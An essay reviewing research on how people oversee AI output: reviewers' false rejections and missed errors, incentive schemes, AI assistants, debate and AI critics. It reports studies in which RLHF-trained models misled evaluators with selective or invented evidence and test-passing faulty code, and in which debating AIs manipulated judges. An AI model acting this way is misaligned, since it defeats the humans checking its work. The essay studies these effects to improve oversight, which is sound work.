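*Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* found that doctors looking for early signs of cancer in the oesophagus disregarded a correct AI suggestion and reached a wrong diagnosis in 16% of cases. Experts were more likely than non-experts to abandon a correct first decision after the AI had confirmed it, so disagreement with the AI can't explain those reversals.

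Not every group of specialists ends up worse off. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* summarises a 2025 study of 223 dermatologists by Küper and colleagues. The dermatologists relied heavily on their own judgment and little on AI advice, but they followed correct advice more than incorrect advice.

Believing oneself an expert may be enough to make a reviewer reject correct work. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), 455 people made personal finance decisions with an AI whose advice was always sound. Each question had two good answers and several bad ones. When the AI advised on every question, people who rated their financial skills highly accepted 38.2% of its recommendations on the final two questions, while everyone else accepted 73.4%.

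Some of those refusals did no harm, because the person had already picked the other good answer. But when their first answer was bad, the self-rated experts accepted 57% of the AI's corrections early in the experiment and 41% later on, a fall that could be due to chance. In a second group, where the AI gave no advice on two of the middle questions, the self-rated experts' acceptance did not fall, and they reported less mental effort. Wolczynski and colleagues suggest that constantly weighing advice against their own opinion tires experts, who then stop doing it. If so, a manager's false-rejection rate could rise over a long day of reviewing even if the work and the manager's knowledge stayed the same.

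In a lie-detection experiment with 373 people, Loconte and colleagues found that the more confident the AI was, the further people departed from its judgment, especially when it judged a statement to be a lie. This was partly because people overestimated their own ability to spot lies. The researchers also suggest that people assume others are honest and are reluctant to accuse anyone. A reviewer may similarly assume that a well-loved shop is profitable, and reject a correct analysis that shows it is losing money.

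### Whether the "AI-made" label matters

A reviewer might also reject correct work simply because an AI produced it. To test this, researchers have to show people identical work under different labels, because AI work and human work usually differ in other ways. *What's the Difference?* (2026), a paper about voice assistants for self-diagnosis, describes an earlier experiment of this kind on advice. People who heeded the advice used it to a similar extent whether the label credited an AI or other people. Their confidence depended more on whether the advice agreed with their first judgment than on the label. The comparison leaves out people who ignored the advice, so the label could still have affected how many people heeded it.

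An office can run the same test on its own reviewers by giving half of them a set of seeded pieces labelled as the AI's work and the other half the same pieces labelled as a colleague's. If the AI label raises both the false-rejection rate and the catch rate, it has lowered the reviewers' threshold for rejecting work. Hiding the label would undo the change, though a little extra suspicion is reasonable if the AI makes more mistakes than the colleague.

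### When the reviewer is right to object

Work can pass a formal test and still be unfit for use, so some apparent false rejections are good decisions. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) had nine primary care physicians review an AI's suggestions, then scored the physicians' plans against published medical guidelines. With the AI's help, the plans covered 70.0% of the guidelines' recommendations. The physicians often deliberately left out some of the AI's suggestions. A language model can list every textbook test and specialist referral, but a doctor with a short appointment and a limited budget may reasonably leave a low-yield test for a later visit. Scoring the plan only against the guideline would count each such omission as a failure.

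The test can also be wrong. One task in Farrag's replication asked for the smallest number whose factorial is divisible by a given number. The task's example gave 4 as the answer for 5, but the factorial of 4 is 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, or 24, which isn't divisible by 5. The official solution passed the audit despite making a similar mistake for 7, so a reviewer who rejected that solution was right.

Farrag eventually found faults in 79 programs that had passed the audit as correct. Farrag found 39 of these in one round of checks on rejected programs, and a reviewer had already named the fault in 29 of the 39. Because Farrag checked rejected programs most closely, faults may remain in accepted ones, and the corrected false-rejection rates may be slightly too low.

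Whether some of the objections are valid depends on how people will use the program. Several programs failed only at the limits of the numbers a computer can store. If those programs count as correct, the reviewers' false-rejection rate with the fullest request is 8.7% instead of 5.9%. Both figures are defensible, because a program that adds up a shop's takings will never process numbers at those limits, but one that handles encryption keys might.

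This reply doesn't apply to every false rejection, since the tutors and the ear specialists rejected advice that was correct by any useful standard. To find out which kind of rejection it is seeing, an office can ask reviewers to record what each rejected piece gets wrong, or why it would be unusable even if correct, and have a specialist check a sample of the reasons. If the specialist often agrees that correct work was unusable, the office should change what it asks the AI to produce. It should also decide what counts as correct before choosing the seeded pieces for its next test, so that reviewers don't lose marks for rejecting an accurate but useless analysis.

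## Why reviewers accept wrong work

A wrong analysis can get past the manager in two ways. The manager may see nothing wrong with it, or may see a problem and send it out anyway. The catch rate depends on both:

catch rate = share of errors noticed × share of noticed errors rejected

If the manager catches 20 of the 40 wrong analyses, they may have noticed problems in only those 20, or they may have noticed problems in 28 and let eight pass. In the first case, more time or better evidence could help. In the second, the office needs to find out why the manager didn't act on their doubts about the eight.

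### Rare errors are easier to miss

People are more likely to miss what they are looking for when it rarely appears. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect, and know it best from visual search, such as looking for a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools in pictures of jumbled objects. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when one picture in a hundred did. Someone who rarely finds anything may stop looking sooner, or need stronger evidence before saying something is there.

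The effect also appears when people judge one item at a time, as a reviewer does. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed two experiments in which 96 students sorted pictures of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy ones. The students knew before each round what share of the cells was cancerous, which ranged from 10% to 90%. When cancerous cells were rarer, students missed a larger share of them and wrongly flagged a smaller share of the healthy ones. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, students missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones.

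Pooling several people's answers usually reduced both kinds of mistake, but at 10% it made the misses worse. The majority verdict of seven students missed more cancerous cells than a single student did. If each reviewer catches an error with probability p, and they decide independently, a majority of three catches it with probability:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

A majority vote strengthens whatever most reviewers already tend to do. Three reviewers who each catch 70% of errors would catch 78% by majority vote, but three who each catch 30% would catch only 22%. If the weaker group instead rejected any analysis that at least one member objected to, it would catch 66% of errors. But if each reviewer rejects 5% of correct work, the group would reject 14% of it.

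Epping and colleagues then ran a field experiment with 290 people on DiagnosUs, an app on which people compete for small prizes by labelling medical images. A third of the images had known answers, and the app told people whether they had got those right. One in five of the other, unlabelled images showed a cancerous cell. Among the images with known answers, the share showing a cancerous cell was one in five for some people and half for others.

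When one in five test images was cancerous, individuals missed about 35% to 40% of the cancerous cells among the unlabelled images and wrongly flagged about 10% to 15% of the healthy ones. When half were, people missed fewer and flagged more, and the two error rates came much closer together. The unlabelled images were the same in both cases. (Adding more cancerous test images did raise the overall share of cancerous cells that people saw, from 20% to 30%.)

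Pooling answers only partly solved the problem. With the rarer test images, the majority verdict of nine people still missed 28% of the cancerous cells. Other people gave a probability that each cell was cancerous, and Epping and colleagues used the test images to correct each person's tendency to guess too high or too low. This correction raised individual misses to nearly 60% of cancerous cells and cut false alarms to about 3% of healthy ones. Averaging nine corrected answers barely helped because the averages were too low, even though they separated cancerous from healthy cells well. When the researchers also corrected the average, the group missed only about 9% of cancerous cells and wrongly flagged about 3% of healthy ones.

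The correction made individuals miss more cancerous cells, but it reduced their total mistakes from about 17.5 to about 14 per 100 images, taking the middle of the ranges above. When cancerous cells are rare, a person who wants to be right as often as possible should call most doubtful cells healthy. So the prevalence effect can be a sensible response to rare errors if a miss and a false alarm do equal harm, but it becomes a problem when a miss does more harm.

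A better AI can therefore lower its reviewer's catch rate. Suppose the manager keeps the same discrimination (a d′ of 0.84) and always uses the threshold that gives the most right decisions. They would catch 48% of the wrong analyses from an AI that is 60% accurate, but only 11% from one that is 80% accurate. The more accurate AI makes half as many errors, but the number the manager misses falls only from 21 to 18 in every 100 analyses. Real reviewers may not adjust their threshold this much, and nobody in the cell experiments was checking an AI's answers, so the size of the effect in an office is uncertain.

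An office could counteract the effect by adding more wrong pieces to its seeded items and telling the manager after each item whether they judged it correctly. Epping and colleagues advise measuring performance on a separate set with a realistic share of errors. Otherwise, the measurement would reflect the extra suspicion created by the feedback.

### Careful checking becomes expensive

Reviewers may also check less carefully because they rarely find an error. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School argue that as AI errors become rarer, employers must pay more to keep people checking carefully (summarised in Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*). *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) sets out a more general version of this argument and its assumptions.

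In their model, the AI is wrong with probability p. The reviewer chooses how much effort to make, and more effort finds and fixes a larger share of the errors, q. The finished work is then correct with probability:

1 − p(1 − q)

The employer can't see the effort, only whether the work turns out to be correct, and pays accordingly. Suppose a careful check costs the manager £5 worth of effort and fixes half of the AI's errors, while waving the analysis through costs nothing and fixes none. The office pays a bonus for every analysis that proves correct. Careful checking raises the manager's chance of a bonus by half of p, so it is worth the effort only if:

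bonus × p × 50% ≥ £5

| AI accuracy | Bonus needed for each correct analysis | Average bonus per analysis if the manager checks carefully | Average bonus per analysis if the manager accepts everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | £25 | £20 | £15 |
| 90% | £100 | £95 | £90 |
| 98% | £500 | £495 | £490 |

Careful checking earns the manager an extra £5 in every row, which just covers the effort. The office pays the rest of the bonus for work that the AI would have got right anyway. Halving the AI's error rate doubles the bonus needed.

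Checking only a random sample doesn't avoid the problem, because nearly every sampled piece will be correct whether or not the manager looked at it. Yin and colleagues prove that the required pay grows without limit under any scheme based only on accuracy, although the rise they can guarantee is much slower for complicated schemes.

The argument assumes that reviewers know the AI's error rate and weigh only money against effort, not professional pride or the fear of losing a job. It also assumes that reviewers never spoil correct work and that employers can't fine them. If employers could fine reviewers, the cost need not rise as it does in the table. With the 98% accurate AI, a £500 fine for every wrong analysis would motivate the manager as much as a £500 bonus for every correct one. A careful manager would lose an average of £5 per analysis, which the office could make up by raising their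 salary. But few people would want a job in which even a careful worker loses £500 once in every hundred analyses.

Yin and colleagues propose paying reviewers for catching seeded errors. If 5% of the analyses contain a planted error and careful checking catches half of those, a £200 bonus for each catch earns a careful reviewer £5 per analysis on average, however accurate the AI becomes. Their scheme requires the reviewer to supply the right answer to earn the bonus. A scheme that asked only for a verdict would also have to deduct money for rejecting planted analyses known to be correct, or reviewers could collect every bonus by rejecting everything. Yin and colleagues tested their method on existing data and assumed that reviewers behave as their model predicts, so the scheme still needs a trial with real people.

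Some evidence suggests that people make less effort with a better AI. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a field experiment by Dell'Acqua, 181 professional recruiters reviewed 44 résumés, some with AI recommendations. Collins reports in *Human-AI collaboration* that recruiters with the better AI spent less time on each résumé and followed its recommendations blindly, while those with the worse AI stayed more alert and critical. The recruiters may have worked out that checking wasn't worth the effort, or simply trusted the better AI more.

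Employers can respond by making the work easier to check. In Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon says anything that makes inspection faster or easier will improve results. In the example, halving the effort of a check halves every bonus in the table. It also helps if people can tell where the AI is likely to fail. Suppose the AI that is 98% accurate overall is wrong about 20% of the shops with unusual leases. A £50 bonus would be enough to make the manager check those shops carefully, compared with £500 for checking every shop. An employer who can do neither might reasonably stop reviewing and accept occasional failures, or even, as Wharton notes, prefer a less reliable AI because it keeps people engaged.

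### Wrong work that looks right

Reviewers can also miss more errors because the errors have become more convincing. Developers train language models partly on people's ratings of their answers, which makes the kinds of answer people like more common. If raters can't tell some wrong answers from right ones, training rewards those wrong answers too.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes models' wrong answers more convincing. Evaluators had three to ten minutes to judge each answer. They approved more answers after the training, but the answers were no more likely to be correct. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose by 24 percentage points for questions about long stories and by 18 points for computer programs. The trained models defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence,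 and wrote faulty programs that were harder to read and could still pass the evaluators' own tests.

An 18-point drop would take the manager's catch rate from 50% to 32%. If the false-rejection rate and the assistant redoing the work stayed the same, the review would start to do harm once the AI was 71% accurate, rather than 79%.

Wen and colleagues' experiment used far weaker models than those available in late 2026, and developers have since changed how they train models, so its results don't show how any current model performs. But signs of support still sway reviewers. The physicians resisted far less of a model's wrong advice when they thought a cited source backed it.

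As a model improves, its remaining errors can also become harder to spot, even without training that rewards persuasion, because it may stop making the obvious ones first. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check figures that an AI had supposedly copied from tables of companies' greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers had planted the errors. The workers caught 82% of the figures with a mistyped digit and about 77% of those copied from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of the errors that could be spotted only by applying the rules about which emissions count.

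Suppose an AI makes 30 errors, ten of each kind. At these rates, reviewers would catch about 19 and miss about 11. If a better AI makes only the ten errors about rules, reviewers would catch about three and miss about seven. The better AI makes two-thirds fewer errors, but the number that reach the customer falls by only a little more than a third. Reviewers now catch 31% of errors instead of 63%, although they are as careful and capable as before.

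### Doubting oneself before doubting the AI

Reviewers sometimes abandon a correct answer. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) had 48 physicians classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI's help. The researchers told the physicians that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier tests. They had actually written the AI's answers themselves, making 90% of them correct in the first ten cases, 60% in the next ten, 50% in the ten after that, and none in the last ten.

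Half of the physicians saw the AI's answer before they listened. The others gave their own answer first and could then change it. Researchers often recommend the second arrangement because someone who has already worked through a case should find it easier to notice a bad recommendation.

The physicians' accuracy fell from 81% in the first ten cases to 58% in the last ten. Each case had only two possible answers and the AI was wrong in all of the last ten, so the physicians caught 58% of its errors. Those who saw the AI's answer first caught 65%, while those who had to decide before seeing it caught 52%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

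The physicians' answers before seeing the AI's were about as accurate at the end as at the beginning, so the cases hadn't become harder. But from the second set of ten onwards, their final answers were less accurate than their initial ones. They must have swapped right answers for the AI's wrong ones more often than the AI led them to correct a mistake. Having to think through each case first did not stop them from deferring to the AI.

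As the AI got worse, the physicians' confidence in their own answers fell sooner than their trust in the AI, perhaps because of the 96% figure. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the physicians doubted themselves first. Only six of the 48 mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 reported it when the researchers asked directly about changes.

The decline would have been hard to spot from a few cases. Suppose a physician is right 75% of the time alone and makes mistakes unrelated to the AI's. The physician would disagree with a 90% accurate AI about 30% of the time, and with a 60% accurate one about 45% of the time. The physician could easily attribute the increase to chance or to a run of difficult patients. A hospital that counts disagreements across all its physicians would see the change much sooner. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals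 and developers are better placed than individual physicians to detect such failures.

Physicians in the same trial also made the opposite mistake, rejecting correct answers. In the first ten cases, the AI was right nine times, but the physicians scored only 81%. They must have rejected between 10% of its correct answers, if they caught none of its errors, and 21%, if they caught all of them.

The results need some caution because 18 of the 48 participants were final-year medical students, and the AI deteriorated much faster than a real one probably would. In the last ten cases, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture from a different recording, as an extra warning that something was wrong. The mismatch may have confused the physicians and lowered their scores. Still, the trial shows that making people decide first doesn't reliably protect them from a failing AI.

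People's general attitudes to AI affect how readily they defer to it. In a study by Beck and colleagues, 1,230 of the people who checked emissions figures had answered a survey about AI and automation a week earlier. Those with less favourable views caught more of the AI's errors and were more accurate overall. Seeing three correct figures or three wrong ones at the start made no meaningful difference to how people judged the rest.

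The sceptics' higher accuracy doesn't show that an office should choose sceptics as its reviewers. They also rejected more of the correct figures, and four of the seven scored figures were wrong, which favoured anyone inclined to reject. If few of the figures had been wrong, the same readiness to reject could have made the sceptics the less accurate group.

### Seeing an error and letting it pass

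Physicians in the heart-sound trial had good reason to be unsure, because they had to decide whether a faint noise was a murmur. An experiment with Greek teachers removed most of that uncertainty. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 teachers a student's exercise, a list of which of its five answers were right and which were wrong, and a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. Each right answer was worth two points, so 5 wasn't a possible mark. Some teachers saw four right answers, which deserved 8, and others saw one, which deserved 2. Half of the teachers read that a colleague had suggested the mark, and half that an AI had. They then gave their own mark.

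| Suggested mark of 5 | Average distance from the fair mark, colleague's label | Average distance from the fair mark, AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (fair mark 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Too generous (fair mark 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 |

Teachers corrected a harsh mark less when they thought an AI had given it. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimate that harsh marks labelled as AI-given ended up 0.30 points, or 22%, further from the fair mark. The unadjusted averages in the table differ by about 14%. For generous marks, the difference between the labels was small enough to be due to chance.

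The label mattered less than these percentages may suggest. The suggested mark of 5 was three points from the fair mark. On average, teachers corrected about 54% of that error when the harsh mark was labelled as a colleague's and about 47% when it was labelled as an AI's. For the generous mark, they corrected 40% or less under either label. So they left much of the error in place whichever label they saw, even with the right and wrong answers listed in front of them. No group marked the same exercises without a suggestion, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the suggested mark from teachers' reluctance to give a student 2 out of 10.

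It is also unclear why teachers deferred more to a harsh AI. Goulas et al. suggest that its strictness made it seem competent. But teachers in the study rated colleagues as more able than the AI in both cases, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. Teachers gave these ratings after choosing their marks, so some may have been justifying their decision.

Having to correct the work they reject can also lead reviewers to accept more errors. In the emissions experiment, half of the participants had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected one, and the other half did not. Those who had to make corrections rejected fewer figures and accepted more wrong ones. Some may have noticed errors but accepted them to avoid the extra work, while others may have checked less carefully because finding an error would mean having to correct it.

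Beck and colleagues present this mainly as a harmful shortcut, but accuracy didn't fall. It was 68% with the typing requirement and 66% without it, with no clear difference in a fuller analysis. People who had to type a correction also rejected fewer correct figures. Four of the seven scored figures were wrong and three were correct, so accuracy could hold steady only if the false-rejection rate fell by about a third more than the catch rate did. Perhaps having to find the right figure made some people realise that the AI already had it. With a more accurate AI, the requirement would probably improve accuracy. But if missed errors would do serious harm, an office should let the manager reject an analysis with one click and have the assistant do the rest.

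A bonus for accuracy made no clear difference in that experiment, but it was just £0.75 and went only to the top 10% of participants. That incentive is too weak to test Bastani and Cachon's argument about how large a reward has to be.

Reviewers may also fear the consequences of overruling an AI. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports research suggesting that doctors who overrule an AI could be more likely to lose a malpractice case. A doctor who thinks the AI is probably wrong, but isn't certain, then has a personal reason to go along with it. An office creates similar pressure if it makes managers justify rejections but not acceptances.

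An office can find out whether its reviewers miss errors or notice them and let them pass by asking them to rate their doubt about each seeded piece before deciding what to do with it. The experts who scored teaching videos gave low agreement ratings to many of the AI's planted errors but seldom changed their own scores in response. If the manager's doubts are no higher for wrong pieces than for correct ones, the manager isn't seeing the errors. If the doubts are clearly higher but the wrong pieces still go out, more training in spotting errors won't help much, and the office should look at the extra time, expense or blame that a rejection brings the manager.

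## Helping reviewers with AI assistants, AI critics and debate

A reviewer who struggles to tell good work from bad can ask an AI for help. The AI might suggest answers, split the task into easier questions, criticise the work, or debate it with another AI while the reviewer watches. This help is meant to improve the reviewer's discrimination, but it can also make it worse, because the assisting AI may make the same mistakes as the AI that did the work.

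### Where people and the model disagreed

In July and August 2026, Shi and colleagues tested two kinds of help. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on their 3,957 AI safety questions, such as whether a household robot should carry out an order or whether an AI's message was deceptive. At least three people answered each question without help, and at least three answered it with each kind of help. The most common answer in each group counted as the committee's answer.

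Without help, the committees did almost as well as the model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, but on different questions:

| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee right | 49.8% | 12.7% | 62.5% |
| Committee wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% | 37.5% |
| Total | 65.3% | 34.7% | 100% |

Someone who always knew whether to believe the committee or Sonnet would be right 78.0% of the time, 12.7 points more often than Sonnet alone. Google's Gemini 3 Flash was slightly more accurate than the committees, but the committees corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did in seven of the eight sets of questions. Reviewers can therefore be useful even when they are less accurate than the AI, provided they keep making different mistakes from it.

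### Suggested answers and divided tasks

With the first kind of help, people saw up to three possible answers from Sonnet, each with a short reason, and then gave their own answer. Seeing an alternative might help someone notice that Sonnet's top answer was wrong. The researchers shuffled the answers and hid Sonnet's confidence in each to discourage people from simply following the model.

The second kind of help was meant to direct people's effort to the parts the AI was unsure about. Gemini split each question into smaller ones and answered each of those several times. If its answers to a smaller question mostly agreed, it filled in that answer, which the person could change. Otherwise, it left the answer blank for the person to fill in. Gemini then split the unresolved parts further or combined everything into a final response for the person to check.

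| | Suggested answers (Sonnet) | Divided task (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|
| Committee accuracy overall | 62.5% → 61.7% | 62.5% → 64.5% |
| Accuracy where that model was wrong | 36.7% → 20.6% | 36.2% → 21.8% |
| Accuracy where that model was right | up 7.3 points | up 11.5 points |

Overall accuracy changed little, but the committees' answers could correct far fewer of Sonnet's mistakes. When the committees saw Sonnet's suggestions, they were right and Sonnet wrong on only about 7% of questions, down from 12.7% without them. Someone who always knew whether to believe the committee or Sonnet would therefore be right only about 72% of the time, instead of 78%.

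Listing alternative answers seldom helped people correct the AI's mistakes. When Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another on the list was right, people who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time on questions about deception and 16% of the time on questions about which of two replies a user had preferred. Splitting the task into smaller questions mostly gave people AI answers to approve. On questions about different cultures, Gemini answered 96% of the smaller questions, and in 86.5% of sessions it answered all of them.

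In one question, an AI trading agent bought shares after receiving insider tips and told its manager that it had considered the tips. According to the answer key, the message wasn't deceptive because it disclosed the tips. All three people without help got this right. All three who saw Sonnet's suggestions called the message deceptive, the answer Sonnet favoured, but they were less confident than the people without help.

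Help can also lead people to wrong answers when the AI is right. Another question asked for a Danish film director born exactly 24 years after a certain kind of singer and 60 years after a Danish producer. Gemini's final answer was correct, but people saw only its smaller questions, some with answers filled in. The three people who had this help each started from a different fact and arrived at a different wrong director. One of the three people without help found the right one.

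The effect varied widely by topic. Both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points on questions about when to treat groups of people differently, which people answered poorly on their own. Sonnet's suggestions lowered accuracy by 26.3 points on factual questions that required a web search. Part of that fall may come from poorer suggestions, because Sonnet could not search while helping, although it could when the researchers measured its own accuracy. On detailed plans that would have had a robot do something dangerous, accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with suggestions and to 84.9% with divided tasks.

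These comparisons are observational, and different people answered under each condition, so some of the differences may come from who took part. But a less able group should do worse whether the model was right or wrong. People with help did worse where the model was wrong and better where it was right, which is the pattern that copying the model would produce.

### Why choosing between the answers gained almost nothing

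If people and AI make different mistakes, an office could collect both answers and choose between them. Suppose it starts with the AI's answer and sometimes replaces it with the committee's. If it accepts a share u of the helpful replacements and a share v of the harmful ones, then:

change in accuracy = (12.7% × u) − (15.5% × v)

Settling each disagreement by coin toss would lower accuracy by 1.4 points. To gain anything, the office must accept helpful replacements at more than 1.22 times the rate it accepts harmful ones. If it accepted 60% of the helpful ones and 45% of the harmful ones, accuracy would rise by only about 0.6 points.

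Shi and colleagues tried to make this choice using confidence. They measured how often a right answer came with more confidence than a wrong one, where 50% is chance. The figure was 73% for Sonnet's stated confidence, 68% for Gemini's, and 64% for agreement among the three people. These signals are too weak to accept most of the helpful replacements without also accepting many harmful ones.

The researchers tested 260 combinations of question set, confidence measure and human–AI pairing, with several rules for choosing in each. Even with the best rule for each combination, picked after seeing the test results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the better source alone. Adjusting the confidence scores so that "80% sure" meant right 80% of the time didn't solve the problem, because right and wrong answers still had overlapping scores.

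Some rules hardly used people at all. One chose Gemini's answer on every question, so it missed all 418 corrections that people could have made. Rules based on confidence also fail when a model keeps repeating the same wrong answer. On dangerous robot tasks, Sonnet sometimes gave the same answer in all five attempts while all three people disagreed with it. One rule broke such ties in the model's favour and rejected 39 correct human answers. An office that asks the manager to check only the analyses the AI is unsure about will likewise miss the manager's corrections to analyses where the AI is confident but wrong.

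### Checking an answer with online research

Recchia and colleagues tested another possible remedy, giving reviewers more time and access to outside sources. They gave 106 British freelancers 48 two-choice questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants first said how likely each answer was, then read an answer from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time. They spent about 20 minutes researching online, without using AI, and then gave their final probabilities.

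Half of the participants also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. The list didn't help. People with it were right 73% of the time and people without it 74%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. For the 12 questions GPT-4 had got wrong, specialists later judged that only 39% of the suggested lines of research were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

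Both groups scored about the same as if they had accepted every GPT-4 answer. Since there were only two possible answers, 74% accuracy means that in every 100 answers, people rejected about one more correct answer than wrong answers, which offset any errors they caught.

On average, doing research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research helped them somewhat to tell the two apart. But many treated finding no contradicting evidence as a reason to believe the AI, and one participant concluded from this that GPT-4's answer must be right. A non-expert may find no such evidence because they don't know where to look.

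Recchia and colleagues judge oversight methods by whether they beat simply deferring to the AI. A method that raises people's accuracy from 50% to 74% fails this test if the AI alone scores 75%. In Shi and colleagues' study, people with divided tasks scored 66.5% on the questions reserved for testing, narrowly beating Gemini's 64.9% but not Sonnet's 67.0%.

Withholding the AI's conclusion may work better. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment by Jain and colleagues in which people relied on an AI more appropriately when they saw its search results and evidence but not its conclusion. Shi and colleagues also suggest having people decide before they see any advice, although that did not protect the physicians in the heart-sound trial.

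### Debate

In a debate, two AIs argue for different answers to the same question and attack each other's claims, and a human reviewer picks the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their judges. For example, one AI might argue that a shop covers its costs and another that it doesn't, with the manager as judge.

The method depends on true claims being easier to defend than false ones. Someone defending a false total has to explain away every figure that contradicts it, while the opponent only needs to expose one bad formula. The manager might never have found that formula but may recognise the problem once the opponent points it out.

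Recchia and colleagues summarise early experiments by Michael and colleagues (2023) and Khan and colleagues (2024) in which debate led to better judgments than "consultancy", where a single adviser argues for one answer. But the advisers argued for the wrong answer half the time, which made consultancy a much easier baseline to beat than an AI that is usually right.

Recchia and colleagues also ran a small test of a related idea against a more realistic standard, the accuracy of the AI by itself. In it, 192 people answered difficult questions while chatting with GPT-3.5, which alone was right 75% of the time. People who only chatted were right 69% of the time. Those who also read one argument for each possible answer were right 73% of the time, still slightly less often than the AI.

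In a debate, judges may also side with the better debater, even when that debater is wrong. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, October 2026) tested this with detective stories. Two AIs accused different suspects, one guilty and one innocent, and spoke three times each. Each of the 369 judges read one debate but not the original story, and earned a bonus for naming the culprit.

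In most of the debates, the researchers had one side use one of four manipulative styles: repeating an early claim to anchor the judge's view, writing at greater length, using technical jargon, or relying on faulty logic. The manipulative side was sometimes telling the truth. Overall, manipulation moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the four styles ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but each was based on too few judges to rule out chance.

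The effect might be smaller in ordinary debates, because Liu and colleagues told the AIs to use these styles and kept only debates in which the manipulation swayed at least one of six language models. They didn't test whether AIs would learn to manipulate judges without being told to. It seems plausible that AIs would if developers trained them to win debates, since training would reward whatever sways a judge.

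Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues interpret this as an effect of speaking order, but the experiment used only four stories, and the truthful side always spoke first in the same two. Those two stories may simply have been easier. The more worrying result is that the two figures average about 52%, barely better than a coin toss, even though both sides had the same evidence and every chance to expose each other's errors. (The researchers had made the task hard by choosing innocent suspects whom readers of the stories tended to blame.)

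Some judges resisted manipulation better than others. The 88 who correctly identified which side was manipulative chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. Judges whose explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. Attention to evidence may help, or better judges may naturally look for it.

### What AI critics catch, and which of their flags are false

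An AI critic lists the faults in finished work, so the reviewer can consider specific objections instead of searching the whole work for errors. Shi and colleagues note that an early critic, OpenAI's CriticGPT (2024), improved individual people's performance, but people and AI together did no better than the model alone.

Newer critics catch most errors, at least when set up well. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 systems on 357 errors planted in 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The errors ranged from a flipped sign in an equation to percentages that added up to more than 100. The best system found 71% of the errors in the astrophysics papers and 81% in the machine-learning papers.

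The share of errors found depended heavily on the model and the instructions. With a prompt that asked only for a referee's report on the astrophysics papers, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the errors, Claude Opus 4.7 found 36.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%. Detailed instructions raised Gemini's share to 37.3%, but more demanding prompts can also make AI reviewers reject more correct work.

AI critics may not use the tools they have. Given only the short request, Claude Code, a version of Claude that can run programs, wrote no scripts to check the astrophysics papers' numbers and found 28.8% of the errors. With detailed instructions, it wrote 21 scripts and found 61.0%. But it never opened the papers' cited sources, although it could have. A system required to read those sources found 46.7% of the planted citation errors, while Claude Code found 26.7%. An office should therefore require important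 checks and confirm that the critic has run them.

Zubeldia and colleagues also ran the critics on copies without planted errors and estimated what share of their flags were false. The share was below 10% for most systems, but this is not a false-rejection rate, because it is a share of flags rather than of correct papers. The researchers' own critic, Skepthical, raised 106 flags on 15 unaltered astrophysics papers, about seven per paper, and only 2.8% were clearly false. Most real work has some faults, so a manager who rejected every analysis with a flag might reject nearly everything. Either the critic needs to rate how serious each fault is, or the manager needs to be able to judge that.

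Flags about mathematics were the least reliable. Among the stronger systems, 30% of these flags were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of flags about general problems such as contradictions within a paper. Mathematical flags made up half of all false flags. Non-experts are also least able to judge them, and they may sound the most authoritative.

The exact percentages depend on the checking method. AI models judged most of the flags, and the program that checked the mathematical ones was part of Skepthical itself. The models date from the first half of 2026, so newer ones may raise fewer false flags. But the difference between 3% and 67% is large enough to justify treating the two kinds of flag differently. An office could act on a flag about a mismatch between the summary and the table, but have someone redo the calculation before accepting a flag that says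 a formula is wrong.

### Errors that leave nothing to point at

AI critics have particular trouble noticing what is missing. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, some by changing text and others by deleting it. The best system, GPT-5.5, found 71, the worst found 30, and all the systems together found 93. The seven they all missed were omissions. In one paper, Litvak deleted the statement that the researchers had reported every measure and every excluded participant. No system asked whether the researchers had left out unfavourable results, as a careful reader would.

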